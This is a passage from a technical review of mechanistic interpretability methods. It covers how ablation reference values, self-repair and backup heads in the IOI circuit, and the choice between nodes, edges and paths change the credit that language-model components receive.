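The two effects differ by the interaction between the component and its bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues work out how large this interaction can be. Between the two inputs, let δ_M be the change in what the component writes and δ_B the change in what the bypass carries. If the output is a smooth function of the residual stream, then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ · H · δ_B

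|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (greatest curvature),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs that define the interaction. Noising and denoising differ in what the bypass carries, so their results can differ only if moving the bypass changes how steeply the output responds to the component. Second derivatives measure exactly that.

In the small network, a is the component and b is the bypass. Both move by 1 and the second derivative is −1, so the interaction is −1. If both moved by 0.1, the interaction would be −0.01.

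The bound helps explain the correlations. The subject-verb prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, so both distances are small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the activations of six IOI heads gradually toward their reference values and found that the interaction was roughly proportional to the distance.

The bound limits the size of the interaction, but a small interaction can still reorder heads whose own effects are smaller. This may be why the correlation for gender bias is only 0.603, even though an earlier study of gender bias found noising and denoising effects of about the same size.

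The interaction is also zero if the later layers respond additively to the component and the bypass, which explains why most of the Tracr programs have almost no interaction. An interaction can arise in these programs only if an operation that reads the component's output also reads something else that differs between the two inputs, for example when it compares two counts. Even in the 30 programs with interactions, the interaction is zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changes the output.

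Even when we know the whole program, as with Tracr, its circuit can depend on the choice of replacement value. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examine a Tracr program that reports, at each position, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One connection supplies only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if its signal is replaced with zeros, which destroys this information, but not if it is replaced with the signal from another input, which changes nothing. Three search algorithms that patch in values from other inputs had seemed to recover the true circuit only partly. Miller and colleagues found that this reference circuit had been defined using zeros, and that all three algorithms scored perfectly against one defined using values from other inputs.

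### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

Many studies remove a component without choosing a particular reference prompt. They replace its activation with one of four values:

- **Zero ablation** uses zeros.
- **Mean ablation** uses the component's average over a set of inputs.
- **Resample ablation** uses its value on another input, often chosen at random.
- **Optimal ablation** uses whichever constant does the least damage to the model's performance.

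Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

The choice of replacement matters even in the small network. Suppose b is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a is independently 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Ablating a affects the output only when b is 0. The average squared error is 0.45 with zero ablation, 0.09 with resampling and 0.045 with the mean, which is the optimal constant here. The errors differ by up to a factor of ten, even though none of the replacements contains any information about the actual value of a.

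*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains such differences by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the error that the replacement introduces into later layers by resembling a different input or conflicting with the rest of the activations. Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should reflect only deletion, and so should depend on how well the model could perform without the component's information. A random replacement that doesn't depend on the input can't beat the best constant, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must therefore be spoofing.

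By this measure, most of the damage in earlier studies was spoofing. On the IOI task, for the median component of GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resample ablation and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. The methods differed less in how they ranked components. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from reference prompts with unrelated names. The correlations were 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

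Optimal ablation answers Li and Janson's question well, but other questions are also legitimate. The best constant keeps whatever the component writes on every input, so a head that always helps in the same way gets no credit. On the IOI task, this could include a head that makes the model produce a name. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include that mechanism, and mean ablation if the analysis should assume it.

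### How far circuit scores move

In the original evaluation, the IOI circuit reproduced 87 percent of the model's logit difference under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues obtained scores from below 0 to above 100 percent by varying the replacement values, the token positions and whether they patched whole components or single connections, so the replacement values account for only part of this range.

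Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the choice of replacement values can change which of two circuits scores better. They took published circuits and swapped some of their connections for others, keeping the size constant. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's when everything outside the circuit was replaced with resampled, mean or zero values. They also measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, or a valid year for the greater-than task. They counted a pair as misranked if the score favoured the circuit that did worse on the new prompts.

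| Pairs compared | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published circuit and a variant | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| IOI, two variants | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than, published circuit and a variant | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Greater-than, two variants | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |

For greater-than, zero ablation did worse than chance. For IOI, mean ablation had the most errors. Resampling looks best overall, but Geng and colleagues also used resampling when they measured the answers on new prompts, which gave it an advantage. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the replacements give different results than that resampling is right.

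They then took 100 misranked pairs from circuits that search algorithms had found, and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of them, restoring about 5 percent of the signal groups was enough. However, they tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, and such a search could probably reverse some correct rankings too.

A circuit can also fail completely when the replacement changes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds its circuits by patching in values from a reference prompt. When the researchers switched to mean ablation on a Python documentation completion task, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had zero accuracy, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation,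 but mean ablation produced much more complete circuits. A high score can therefore result from using an easier replacement.

### Black, grey and white images

Accumulated gradients also need a reference input. Liu and colleagues compared four on their digit-recognition network: their usual black image, a grey image, a white image and the average of all the images. They used the 16,384 paths from the silent neuron to the logit for 3, and 1,012 images of a 3. None of the four references shows a particular digit, so one might hope they would all give the same explanation.

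When Liu and colleagues compared the strongest paths for a black baseline with those for another baseline, the two lists generally shared at least 80 percent of their paths, whether they included the top 10, 100 or 1,000. On most images, nearly all of the strongest paths also kept their sign, but on a few images almost all of them reversed. In these cases, the neuron's activation on the image lay between its activations on the two baselines, so it rose from one baseline to the image and fell from the other. The signs in the small network reverse for the same reason when the reference changes from 0 to 2.

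The image-by-image comparisons leave out 471 images for the grey baseline, 486 for white and 452 for the average image. On these images the neuron was off along the whole line from the new baseline to the image, so every path had a share of exactly zero and there was nothing to rank. With the black baseline and the same number of steps, every image had some paths with nonzero shares. The comparisons therefore omit images where the black baseline gives credit to some paths and the new baseline gives none, although the amounts may be small.

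Averaging the shares over all 1,012 images avoids this problem. The averaged rankings overlapped about as much, and none of the top 1,000 paths changed sign. We can therefore be more confident about which paths matter for images of a 3 in general than for any single image. In the mouse retina model, replacing the average frame with a uniform grey screen also made little difference, and the two rankings of the 256 paths had a correlation of 0.96.

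### A different question or an unreliable score?

Defenders of reference inputs argue that a head's score should change with the reference, because different references test different things. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it represents the landmark. A head can matter for the language but not the landmark, or the reverse. Miller and colleagues also conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same heads under removal and both directions of patching, without assuming that one circuit will be right for all three.

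A change of question doesn't explain all the variation in scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) calls a component's effect a "volatile random variable rather than a fixed property" because scores on single inputs vary so much. In the IOI measurements, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs of prompts was larger than the average effect for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, even though every pair used the same kind of reference, with three unrelated names. With 1,000 pairs the averages are still precise, but they may describe few individual prompts well.

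If rankings differ only because different references measure different effects, we should be able to predict which components a new reference will favour, and references that measure the same effect should agree. Head 5.5's fall in the ranking when the names are swapped fits this explanation, and Liu and colleagues' averaged rankings agree across baselines. Some scores are also much less sensitive to the reference than others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested two ways of finding backup heads with four kinds of replacement, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing heads one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, while a ranking that accounts for other removed heads scored between 0.94 and 0.97. Since the network was the same, some of the instability must come from the score.

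The sceptical view gains support when replacements meant to remove the same information disagree unpredictably. Geng and colleagues' results come close to this. Zero ablation removes more than mean ablation, but that doesn't explain why zero ablation is so much worse at ranking greater-than circuits, while mean ablation is worse at comparing the published IOI circuit with its variants.

We know what changed when the reference is a prompt, but often not when it is zeros or an average, so the case for treating the reference as part of the question is stronger for prompts. In a fairer test, researchers would use a new reference prompt to predict which heads will rise or fall in the ranking before they run the model.

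## Direct and total effects when components back each other up

The small network d = a + b − ab works as an OR gate. When a = b = 1, each input adds 1 through its direct path, but removing either one leaves d at 1 because the other is sufficient. The direct effect of a is therefore 1 and its total effect is 0, and both are correct measurements of its contribution.

The same question arises in language models, because later components often compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. This self-repair can make a component's total effect much smaller than its direct effect. A better reference input doesn't settle which effect to use, since the two can differ for any reference.

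### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

The best-known example comes from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Its 26 heads fall into seven classes, shown here for the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | carry each name to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | detect that "John" has appeared before |
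| Induction heads | 4 | detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name movers | 3 | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | copy names when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the backups by accident. Most classes had several similar heads, so they checked for copies they had missed by knocking out all three name movers, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They then repeated path patching with those heads knocked out, found other heads writing the right name to the output, and kept the eight with the largest effects.

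Before the knockout, four of these eight heads closely resembled name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and two favoured the subject. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backups or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed from it by 0.46. Testing whether the circuit can do the task therefore gives no reason to include the backups.

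*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how contributions shift between heads when some are removed. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The OR gate shows the same pattern more strongly, since its individual effects are zero.

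### The hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused components to back each other up. This training method randomly switches off parts of a network, so it rewards redundancy. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, which ruled out dropout as a general explanation. They called the behaviour the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

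They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts. They then compared every later layer's direct effect on the most likely token before and after the replacement.

In most layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. After they ablated the attention in layer 18, for example, the attention in layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The attention response mattered more after early ablations, while by layer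 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from MLP blocks.

### Self-repair of single heads

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single heads on ordinary text, using models from several families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

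self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model compensates for the other 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. It ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

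Some of this repair requires no other head or MLP block. The final normalisation divides the stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually reduces this factor to a smaller value S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · (original logit) + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect).

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, because rescaling the stream by 2 percent offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

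Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. This figure is rough, partly because they capped each token's percentage at 0 and 100. They also give 30 percent as the share of self-repair due to normalisation, which is a different quantity.

Another part of the repair came from MLP neurons that had been counteracting the head's effect. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the head's direct effect is x but its total effect is 0.3x. A few neurons often did much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the top neuron made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases where that head mattered most. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt.

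### Dormant backups and counterweights

The OR gate can illustrate two kinds of self-repair. In our network, a and b each add 1, and c subtracts the excess. Another network could give the same output for all values of a and b by computing a + e, where the component e = b(1 − a) writes nothing while a is 1.

| Network | Both inputs present | a removed |
|---|---|---|
| Counterweight: a + b − ab | a adds 1, b adds 1, c subtracts 1 | b adds 1 |
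| Dormant backup: a + b(1 − a) | a adds 1, e adds 0 | e adds 1 |

In both networks, a has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0, so we can't tell from these effects which kind of self-repair occurred. We also need to know what the later component wrote before we removed anything, because b contributed as much as a in the network with a counterweight, while a produced the whole output in the network with a dormant backup.

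Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair releases opposition that was already present in the intact model. They point out that a single ablation can't show whether a later component switches on or responds in proportion to what we remove, so they changed a signal gradually in four models judging whether statements were true.

In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons from their actual activation toward their activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At each step, they measured the contribution of later units, such as single neurons, and fitted a straight line:

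contribution = own + γλ.

Here λ is 1 for the actual signal, 0 at the midpoint and −1 for the opposite signal. The constant "own" is the unit's contribution at the midpoint, and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the signal weakens.

Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. The fitted lines predicted the contributions at intermediate values of λ fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

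These results are good evidence that many components respond in proportion to the lost signal, but weaker evidence that they opposed it beforehand. With b = 1, the counterweight c writes −a and the dormant backup e writes 1 − a. Both are linear in a with slope −1 and differ only by a constant. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its slope alone, so their definition includes e. To tell the two apart, we need the unit's contribution in the intact model. In their intact models, some units opposed the verdict while others did nothing.

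Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in their experiments. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier estimate of 30 percent, because replacing a neuron's activation with the opposite signal may not shorten the stream the way removing a head does.

Other evidence suggests that some backups do act only when a task has been left undone. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the ordinary name movers read, the backups began copying names. They suggest that the stream carries a signal that a name still needs copying, and that the name movers normally remove it. Removing the name movers would leave the signal in place for later heads to act on.

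The two kinds of repair may also occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares fully removing retrieval heads in Pythia-410M with cutting only their direct input to selected later heads. Backup heads contributed more after full removal but not after the cut, so they seem to respond to changes elsewhere in the computation. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of tokens that earlier components already favour, did respond to the cut.

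Components also oppose each other when none has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. A layer's direct effect can therefore include something that the next layer routinely removes. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so results from the IOI circuit may understate the problem in other models.

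### Why some backups change rank

In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' IOI measurements, the four backup heads that resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th of the 144 heads under denoising. But they ranked between 15th and 128th under noising, which measures a head's total effect in the intact model.

The difference between the two effects is the interaction. Together with the denoising effect, its sign separates three types of head:

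| Type | Denoising effect | Interaction | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | positive | negative | name movers and the four backups that resemble them |
| Context-dependent | near zero | positive | previous token, duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads |
| Harmful | negative | positive | negative name movers |

Three of the four backups seem to work alongside the name movers instead of replacing them when the name movers fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers and measured the backups' effects again, and those three had about the same effect as before.

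Other heads did take over. The effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Even the effect of the negative name mover 10.7 changed from −1.25 to 0.27. A negative interaction with the rest of the model therefore does not show which component a head backs up.

Denoising can miss a real backup because it restores what the head wrote in the intact run. In the second version of the OR gate, e writes 0 on both the actual and the reference input, so noising and denoising both give it an effect of 0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that single-component measurements in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

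The paper's method is to remove a chosen group of heads first, then rank the other heads by how much their effects grow. To check whether any comparable damage would reveal the backups, the researchers also removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage to the output, and these removals did not reveal them. However, the method requires knowing which group to remove, and it was less accurate on other groups of heads. Its ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

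Compensation and opposition also explain why replacing all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by only 3.68, while replacing just the circuit's 26 lowers it by 4.75. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so it doesn't come from a few unusual sentences. Replacing every head removes roughly all of the model's usual logit difference, while replacing only the circuit leaves in place other heads that favour the wrong name. If we treated these total effects as shares, the circuit would account for 129 percent of the effect of all the heads.

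### Writers and cancellers

Heads can oppose each other without any self-repair. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) studied how three Pythia models learn a rule from examples in the prompt. Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers labelled A or B, then a fifth pair for the model to label. Wang tested heads individually on one set of prompts and sorted them into "writers", which supported the correct label, and "cancellers", which suppressed it. Wang then removed the two groups separately and together on 500 new prompts.

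The table shows how removal changed the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, for three of the six combinations of model and rule family. The hierarchical rules mostly compare the numbers with a threshold, while the modular rules test whether their sum is divisible by a given number.

| Model and rules | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Sum | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
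| Pythia-410M, hierarchical | −0.25 | +0.29 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, modular | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Pythia-1B, modular | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.79 | −0.78 |

The effect of removing both groups was within 0.09 of the sum of their separate effects in all six cases. In the first row, the two groups seem irrelevant when removed together, although each has a substantial effect on its own. Removing the cancellers adds 0.29 when the writers are present and 0.25 when they are absent. If the cancellers acted only in response to the writers, their effect would have disappeared when the writers were removed, but it was almost unchanged.

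When effects are this close to additive, we can treat the total effect of each group as its contribution. But the result depends partly on the replacement value. The table uses zeros. When Han-yu Wang used average outputs instead, the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the groups' separate effects reached 0.17. The test also compares only the two groups, so heads within a group could still back each other up.

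Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six cases, although the models started at only 55 to 61 percent on a task with two possible answers. These heads can still be useful, because a head's contribution can change sign between tasks. When Pythia-410M had to produce antonyms, removing one of its groups of cancellers lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56.

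### Choosing an effect for a purpose

The two versions of the OR gate show what each measure captures. The last column gives the Shapley value, which is the average of an input's effect when the other input is present and its effect when the other input is absent.

| Network and input | Direct effect | Total effect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight, a | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Counterweight, b | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
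| Dormant backup, a | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Dormant backup, b (through e) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The main argument for the direct effect is that a backup which never acted can't change what another component did. If a wrote the answer, it deserves the credit even if e would have written the same answer without a. The direct effect is therefore a good starting point for explaining one output, and it correctly gives the dormant backup no credit. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of particular events, may help to decide such cases.

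But reporting only the positive direct effects can be misleading. In the counterweight network, a and b together add 2, so we need c's −1 to explain the output of 1. Direct effects also capture little of the influence of heads that act through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads.

The total effect measures how much the output depends on a component, and it is the right choice for predicting what happens if we edit or remove that component alone. It credits the S-inhibition heads for steering the name movers, and it includes any repair the model makes when a component is damaged. Rushing and Nanda point out that incomplete repair often does little harm when we search for a circuit, because we only need to separate important components from unimportant ones. Complete repair is more serious, because a search that removes one component at a time then misses both inputs to the OR gate.

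An average is more useful when we don't know which other components will be working, for example when comparing components that might be removed in many different combinations. It gives redundant components some credit without counting the same output twice. However, it can detect dormant backups only if they are able to respond in each context. Simply averaging the noising and denoising effects of e would still give 0. For head 9.9, this simple average is 1.43, which predicts neither the noising effect of 0.29 nor the denoising effect of 2.58.

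To remove a behaviour, we need to know the total effect of removing a whole set of components together. We have to remove both inputs to turn off the OR gate, although we might wrongly conclude that removing a is enough from its direct effect of 1, or that a is irrelevant from its total effect of 0. In a language model, we would also have to check for new backups after each removal, and we could not assume that a larger set would work better, because removing heads that oppose the behaviour could strengthen it.

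## Whether nodes, edges or paths should receive the credit

Suppose a network outputs 1 when three attention heads, h1, h2 and g, are all present, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives each head 1/3. If we treat h1 and h2 as a single block, there are only two players, and g's share rises to 1/2, even though the network's function and g's computation are unchanged.

Before we divide credit, we have to choose the units that receive it. If we draw the network as a graph, credit could go to nodes (the components), edges (what one component sends directly to another) or whole paths. We also have to choose how finely to divide the network into nodes.

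### Splitting and merging units

The same arithmetic causes trouble for people who pay for training data. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two providers whose data is worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each gets 1/2. If one of them registers under two names and divides the data so that both halves are necessary, that provider's total rises to 2/3, and with k names it rises to k/(k + 1). They prove that no payment rule can give every registered name its exact Shapley value and also remove the incentive to use several names. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this a shell company attack.

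How researchers divide a network into players changes each component's share of the credit. If an output needs both head g and another head, g gets 1/2 when the other head counts as one player. It gets 1/4 when that head's query, key and value count as three players and all of them are necessary.

Splitting can also lower a unit's total. Suppose h1 and h2 can do a job only together, while g can do it alone. Treated as one block, h1 and h2 get 1/2 of the credit and g gets the other 1/2. Treated as separate heads, they get 1/6 each and g gets 2/3, because adding g completes the job unless both heads were added before it. We therefore can't correct for splitting without knowing how the parts interact.

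Changing how the average is weighted doesn't solve the problem either. The Banzhaf value weights every context equally, and in Burnat and Davidson's example the provider with two names still gets 1/2 in total. But the other provider's value falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the three values no longer sum to 1.

### What nodes and edges leave out

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg prefer to credit edges because we can add up the credit on a node's outgoing edges to get the node's total, but can't work out from the total where the node's output went. The difference matters in language models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that circuits for different tasks in Gemma-3-12B overlap much more in their nodes than in their edges, so the tasks seem to reuse components but connect them differently.

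Describing a circuit by its nodes can also make it look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) searched five Pythia models for the edges used to copy a repeated sequence. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when the researchers kept every outgoing edge of the selected components instead of only the selected edges. Much of a circuit's apparent success can therefore come from connections the search discarded.

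Edge credits also leave out which of a head's inputs each later component uses. Suppose a head reads from components p and q and writes to r and s. If r uses only what came from p, s uses only what came from q, and each of these two routes gets one unit of credit, then each of the four edges gets 1. The edges get the same credit if r uses only what came from q and s only what came from p, so only path credits distinguish the two cases.

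### Shares that add up by definition

Path contribution avoids the regrouping problem. Let the output be the product h1 × h2 × g, and let all three rise together from 0 to 1. The share of g is ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3. If we draw h1 and h2 as one block, the block's output is t², so g still gets 1/3 and the block gets 2/3. (This works only if we keep the same starting point. If we treated the block's output as a new input and moved it in a straight line, g would get 1/2 again.)

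This consistency stops two descriptions of one network from contradicting each other, but it doesn't show that the individual paths' shares are correct, because any rule can have it. We can choose any numbers for the individual paths that sum to the output, then define a group's share as the sum of its members' shares. In the small network d = a + b − ab, giving the whole −1 to a → c → d passes this test, as does splitting it equally or calculating Shapley values for the paths and adding them up.

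Group labels also need careful reading because they describe only a path's use of the blocks chosen for the grouping. When Liu and colleagues grouped a vision transformer's paths by their use of heads in blocks 1 and 5, the largest share of credit for photographs of pill bottles went to paths that bypassed the heads of block 1 and used a head in block 5. When they grouped the paths by blocks 1 and 10 instead, nearly all the credit went to paths that bypassed the heads of both, but many of those paths use heads in block 5.

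### How cancellation grows with detail

Because the shares at every level have the same sum, Liu and colleagues could compare how much cancellation each level reveals. For each neuron in the first hidden layer of their digit-recognition network, they took its average contribution to each of the ten logits on images of each of the ten digits, and divided this contribution in two ways: among the neuron's 128 edges to the next layer, and among its 16,384 paths to the logit. They then calculated

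- gross contribution = sum of the positive shares + absolute sum of the negative shares
- net contribution = sum of all the shares
- cancellation = gross contribution / absolute net contribution.

Cancellation was roughly three times as large for paths as for edges across 12,400 combinations of neuron, digit and logit. Two more networks, trained from different random seeds, gave almost the same distributions.

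We should expect some increase, because splitting a share can never lower the gross contribution. Splitting a share of 5 into 3 and 2 leaves the gross contribution at 5, and splitting it into 8 and −3 raises it to 11. If every edge divided into 128 paths of equal size and random sign, the gross contribution would rise about fourteenfold. The threefold rise is much smaller, but real paths vary greatly in size, which also reduces the figure. We therefore can't tell from this result whether training organised the cancellation. An untrained network would be a useful comparison.

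Cancelling paths may be mechanisms, or we may create them by dividing the network too finely. Comparing three small networks that compute the same function can help distinguish these possibilities. The table gives their path contributions at a = b = 1 with a reference of zero.

| Network | Path contributions | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − ab | 1, 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| a + b(1 − a) | 1, 1/2, −1/2 | 2 | 1 |
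| 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Cancellation depends on how a network computes its output as well as on the output itself. In the first network the cancellation is real, because c writes −1 and we can prevent that. But we could redraw the skip connection that carries a as two connections carrying 3a and −2a, which would raise the gross contribution from 3 to 7 without changing anything the network does.

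Paths through several neurons fall between these cases. A neuron receives only the total of its inputs, so the network never handles the paths separately, although we can separate them by giving each its own copy of the input. The argument for calling paths mechanisms is stronger when they behave differently over time or across inputs. In Liu and colleagues' model of the mouse retina, the median ratio of gross to net contribution across 36 cells was 6.2. In the cell they examined most closely, the inhibitory paths became active briefly, just as the excitatory paths peaked. This timing suggests that inhibition sharpens the cell's response, which the net contribution alone would not show.

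### A small fraction of a very large number

Another argument for paths is that the computation seems to be much sparser at that level. Liu and colleagues draw this conclusion from the digit network, where they needed less than 0.1 percent of the paths to account for half of the output, compared with about 1 percent of the edges and nearly 10 percent of the neurons in a layer.

However, these are fractions of very different totals. The network has about 1.6 billion paths to each logit, so 0.1 percent is 1.6 million paths, while 10 percent of a layer is about 13 neurons. The neurons are therefore the better choice for a short explanation.

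Cancellation also makes it easier for a few paths to cover the output, as a → d does alone in the small network. The remaining paths can therefore still be important even when a few paths cover half of the output.

### One function, several graphs

So far we have assumed that we know what the nodes are. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that we can rewrite a network's graph in many ways without changing its output on any input. We can

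- divide an attention layer into heads
- divide the activations by token position
- divide an activation into its projection onto some subspace and a remainder
- divide an activation into its average and the deviation from that average.

The credit depends on how we define the nodes and which reference we use. Suppose a head writes 5 on the actual input and 4 on average. Measured against a reference of zero, the head contributes 5. If we make the average a separate node, the node for the deviation contributes only 1. The average doesn't change when we patch in values from other inputs, so its node counts as unimportant by definition.

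Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues partly limit this problem by using the same reference input for all the patched paths. With a shared input, if we split an unimportant node into parts, those parts are certain to be unimportant when we patch them together.

Different studies of the same task have used different graphs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original IOI study did not use the graph of components and edges that has since become standard. In attribution graphs, many nodes are learned features from a substitute network rather than parts of the original model.

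### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even after we settle on a graph, more than one part of it may explain a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They could interpret each of these as a system of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000.

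The result shows that perfect performance doesn't identify a single circuit. Not all 85 circuits are competing explanations, though, because one may contain another. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we can choose between circuits by simplicity, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra node. They also suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict or control the model.

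Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. They searched for a set of edges that could do the IOI task with every other edge zeroed, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. With either set, the model always ranked the right name above the wrong one. The two sets contain 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges and share only 96, about twice as many as expected by chance.

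The researchers conclude that several distinct mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation, but their own control test makes this doubtful. When they removed the first set, the model preferred the right name only 46 percent of the time, although 1,193 edges of the second set were still in place. Either the 96 edges that the two sets share are essential, or the second set works only when we switch off most of the rest of the model. In both cases, the two sets are not independent mechanisms working side by side.

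Several sufficient sets can also exist without making credit ambiguous. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of 12 neurons in three language models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each. The models had to answer two-step questions, such as one whose intermediate answer is "Simba" and whose final answer is "Scar". Giving the neurons their activations from the first step alone often made a model prefer the intermediate answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group did this, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it too. Such pairs existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model had only weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of 13 where its preference was strong. (Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.)

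The neurons' effects were close to additive, which explains much of this. If many small effects add up and the answer changes at a threshold, different subsets can reach it, especially when it is low. Similarly, the five identical voters have ten smallest sufficient sets, but each voter's Shapley value is 1/5.

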